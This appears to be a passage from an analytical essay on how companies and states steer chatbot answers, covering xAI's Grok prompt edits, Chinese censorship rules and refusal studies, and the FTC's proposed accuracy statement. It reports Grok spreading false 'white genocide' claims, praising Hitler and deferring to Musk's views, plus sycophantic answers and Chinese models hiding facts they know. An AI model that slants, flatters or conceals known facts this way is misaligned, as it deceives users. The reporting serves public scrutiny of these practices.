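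On 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, repeating a false claim that the country's white people are being systematically killed. Musk, who grew up there, had made similar claims. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast's account had asked Grok for a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to review future changes, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

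In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk publicly accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, according to PolitiFact, xAI added lines telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the line about politically incorrect claims.

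That same week xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that Grok 4 also looked up Musk's views on whether to colonise Mars.

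| Episode | What xAI admitted | What it blamed | What outsiders suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| February instruction | The line was in the prompt | A former OpenAI employee acting alone | xAI was protecting its owner |
| May replies | A changed prompt dictated a political answer | An unauthorised modification | Musk or his lieutenants had interfered |
| July prompt lines | It published the lines, and apologised for the antisemitic replies | The wording of Grok's instructions | xAI was acting on Musk's complaints |
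| July searches | Grok 4 looked up Musk's views | The model's reasoning about who had built it | The same, and probably unintended |

Willison had good reason to think the searches were unintended. Grok readily disclosed its system prompt, which did not mention Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it wrote a long comparison of both sides. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Since xAI acted within days, the searches are poor evidence of steering.

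The first two episodes are harder to judge. An employee acting alone could explain either one, but both changes favoured Musk's reputation or his known opinions, which would be a coincidence if the employees weren't thinking of him. They may have been guessing what he would like, in which case he had given them a reason to slant Grok without ordering it. Writing about the July lines, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) said in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

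### Cheap to change, hard to control

Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that editing a system prompt changes a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. Retraining takes data, computing power and staff, whereas adding a line to the prompt takes a few minutes and affects the next conversation.

The New York Times measured how xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt affected its political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's programming interface to test system prompts from different dates on the same 41 political questions, which came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer with the May prompt, but with the 6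 July prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of its answers to the 41 questions had moved to the right.

The reporters also tested a version of Grok without these instructions, which xAI sells to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that xAI's instructions caused the slant.

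But the edits did not do everything Musk seems to have wanted. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* had already found that Grok contradicted Musk in many cases, including on immigration. A vague instruction leaves its interpretation to the model, and xAI presumably did not intend Grok's remarks about Hitler.

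### Why these cases came to light

Outsiders caught the February instruction because they could read it, and the May instruction because Grok followed it even in conversations about baseball. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the podcast would have received the statistics it asked for, and the slant might have gone unnoticed.

The reporters needed a systematic test to measure the milder July shift, and they could run it only because they had the old prompts. xAI's published prompt history may also be incomplete. xAI partly blamed the antisemitic replies on an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, but Willison noted that this text did not appear in the published history. If a company trained a slant into the model itself, there would be no such text to find.

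xAI's record may therefore look worse than that of a company that keeps its prompts secret. It may also understate what xAI did, because the known cases are mostly the clumsy ones.

### What xAI stood to gain and lose

Steering Grok probably brought little direct political gain. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges in which X users called on Grok. About a fifth of the requests from people who used it only once asked it to verify something, so some users were treating it as a fact-checker. But its replies reached limited audiences, and a typical request came five hours after the conversation had started. An owner who wanted to influence voters could do more by changing what X's feed shows them.

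xAI also faced little punishment. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's posts about Hitler, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI and three of its rivals.

Persuasive ability is a poor guide to political steering in this case. The company with the clearest record of giving its chatbot political instructions made the least persuasive model in the tests by Chen, Kalla and Le.

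### Measurements from 2026

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations about abortion, in which simulated users revealed their politics. Grok 4.3 took positions sooner. It answered the first test question for 34% of strongly liberal users, and it was more likely than Grok 3 to answer conservatives. The content of its answers also changed considerably, in a direction that matched Musk's public statements. The audit could not establish whether xAI intended this, and nobody can repeat the comparison because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

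Another result from the audit fits Musk's politics less well. After the abortion questions, the simulated users asked about gun control, and Grok was the only system whose answers matched the political side each user had taken on abortion. Giving liberals liberal answers does not spread Musk's opinions, so this looks more like the sycophancy that training on users' approval can produce.

xAI has also used its model to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which it launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so a slant there can reach people who have never used Grok. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how two encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, signed an abortion ban. Wikipedia describes the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding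 pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text judged the Grokipedia sentence almost certain to come from a supporter of conservatives, and the Wikipedia sentence almost certain not to. The description of DeWine is accurate, though. Checking facts one at a time would not reveal a slant that lies in which facts come first.

### Chinese chatbots and the law

In China, the state decides some of what a chatbot may say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A technical standard issued in 2024 sets out how companies should test for this. They must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. They must also keep at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system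 and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on. A company therefore cannot comply by having its chatbot avoid politics.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often wrong. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

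Such an error could be accidental. China has censored its internet for decades, so a model that learned from Chinese websites may have read little about Liu. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the questions in both Chinese and English. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have done much better in English, but they remained more restricted than the American ones. So intervention by developers is probably the larger cause, although a developer could also have filtered its English training data.

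*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) looked for information that models had learned but usually left out of their answers. It studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often gave false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave correct ones, so their training data almost certainly covered the protests. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app saw some answers appear and then vanish, which suggests that a separate filter removed text the model had already written.

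Training data can also slant a model's answers. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, compared models' answers in the simplified characters of mainland China with those in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. They found signs that mainland censorship had carried over into the simplified-character answers. A company outside China can pass on this slant without intending to or even knowing it.

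The law adds a term to the profit condition, because a Chinese company can also lose money by not steering. If s is the penalty for refusing to steer and p is the chance that the state imposes it, steering pays when

g + ps > d[F + δL/(1−δ)]

In the earlier example with no fine, the expected loss from steering was 1.8. Even if steering earns nothing (g = 0), it is worthwhile when the company faces a 50% chance of a penalty above 3.6 for refusing to steer. In practice, a company that refuses can lose its whole domestic chatbot business.

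Two companies with different legal duties have released versions of the same model, DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, so anyone could run or modify it. The American company Perplexity then retrained it on about 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 topics censored in China, and released a version that answered questions the original had refused. Keeping the refusals would have taken no extra work, but Perplexity had no Chinese regulator to satisfy and its customers wanted answers.

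### The FTC's proposed statement

In July 2026 the US government argued that American states were also pushing AI companies to distort their models' answers. Under an executive order of December 2025, the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In it, the FTC warns that a company may be tempted to "alter or steer" outputs against consumers' reasonable expectations, including to comply with a state law. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces part of the text.

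The legal theory is based on the ban on deceptive practices. AI companies say or imply that their systems aim for accurate and objective answers, and consumers rely on this. A company that deliberately pursues a different aim without disclosing it therefore misleads them, even if a state law prompted this. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC generally treats errors from technical limitations differently, and that a company could protect itself with a disclosure too prominent to miss. The agency's announcement (2026) adds that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

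The main example is Colorado's AI law, which originally required companies to avoid outputs that might lead to worse outcomes for some groups, even unintentionally. The state had already repealed those rules, as Sequeira notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). But the FTC also objects to the revised version, which can make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from customers' use of their products, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

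If a company corrects a hiring assistant that ranks women below equally qualified men, the correction could count as steering towards an undisclosed goal under the FTC's theory. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the agency wrongly treats removing bias as making a system less accurate.

This disagreement is about the baseline. To say that a company altered an answer, one has to know what the unaltered answer would have been. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that no such answer exists, because developers cannot turn a raw language model into a usable assistant without choosing which responses to reward. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly says that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems.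 The objection is sound for a model as a whole but weaker for a particular change. For example, one can see that xAI's July instructions changed Grok's answers without knowing what a perfectly neutral Grok would have said.

The three groups also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from judging which outputs are accurate enough. They warn that a later FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that in 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News over its "Fair and Balanced" slogan because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself. Sayyed (2026) does agree with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception, which already covers specific false claims about what they can do.

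Comments on the FTC's draft policy statement closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

As worded, the theory could apply to Grok, which xAI marketed as truth-seeking while telling it to distrust the media. xAI could reply that it published its prompts, but few users look for them in a code repository, and the FTC says a disclosure in fine print is not enough. Yet the statement's examples of distortion are attempts to correct "historical injustices" or promote "equity", so companies whose politics differ from the administration's are the most likely to fear it.

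### Can "incentive" cover politics?

Legal compulsion fits the incentive explanation well. The Chinese rules were in force before researchers ran most of these tests, and they identify the sensitive subjects and the companies that must comply, so they can be used to predict where refusals should occur. The explanation would have been doubtful if American models had refused the same questions as often, or if Perplexity had kept R1's refusals. But the steering serves the state's preferences more than the company's, so a developer's business model does little to explain it.

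An owner's ideology is harder to fit into this explanation. If we count Musk's satisfaction as part of g and infer it from Grok's behaviour, the explanation would fit anything Grok did. We can avoid this problem for the July changes because Musk complained publicly about Grok's answers before xAI rewrote the prompt. We could have predicted the direction of the rewrite from his complaints, but not how far xAI would go. Strong opinions alone also do not explain why one owner's company intervenes and another's does not.

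A stricter test would use subjects on which Musk disagrees with other conservatives, such as Trump's tax and spending bill, which he publicly opposed in mid-2025. Instructions that served Musk should have led Grok to side with him on the bill, whereas instructions that favoured the Republican Party would have moved its answers towards Trump's position. The Grokipedia study similarly distinguishes between favouring a party, amplifying an ideology and following Musk's own politics. Even if Grok's answers matched Musk's views, that would not prove the match was intended, since Grok 4 looked up his opinions without being told to do so.
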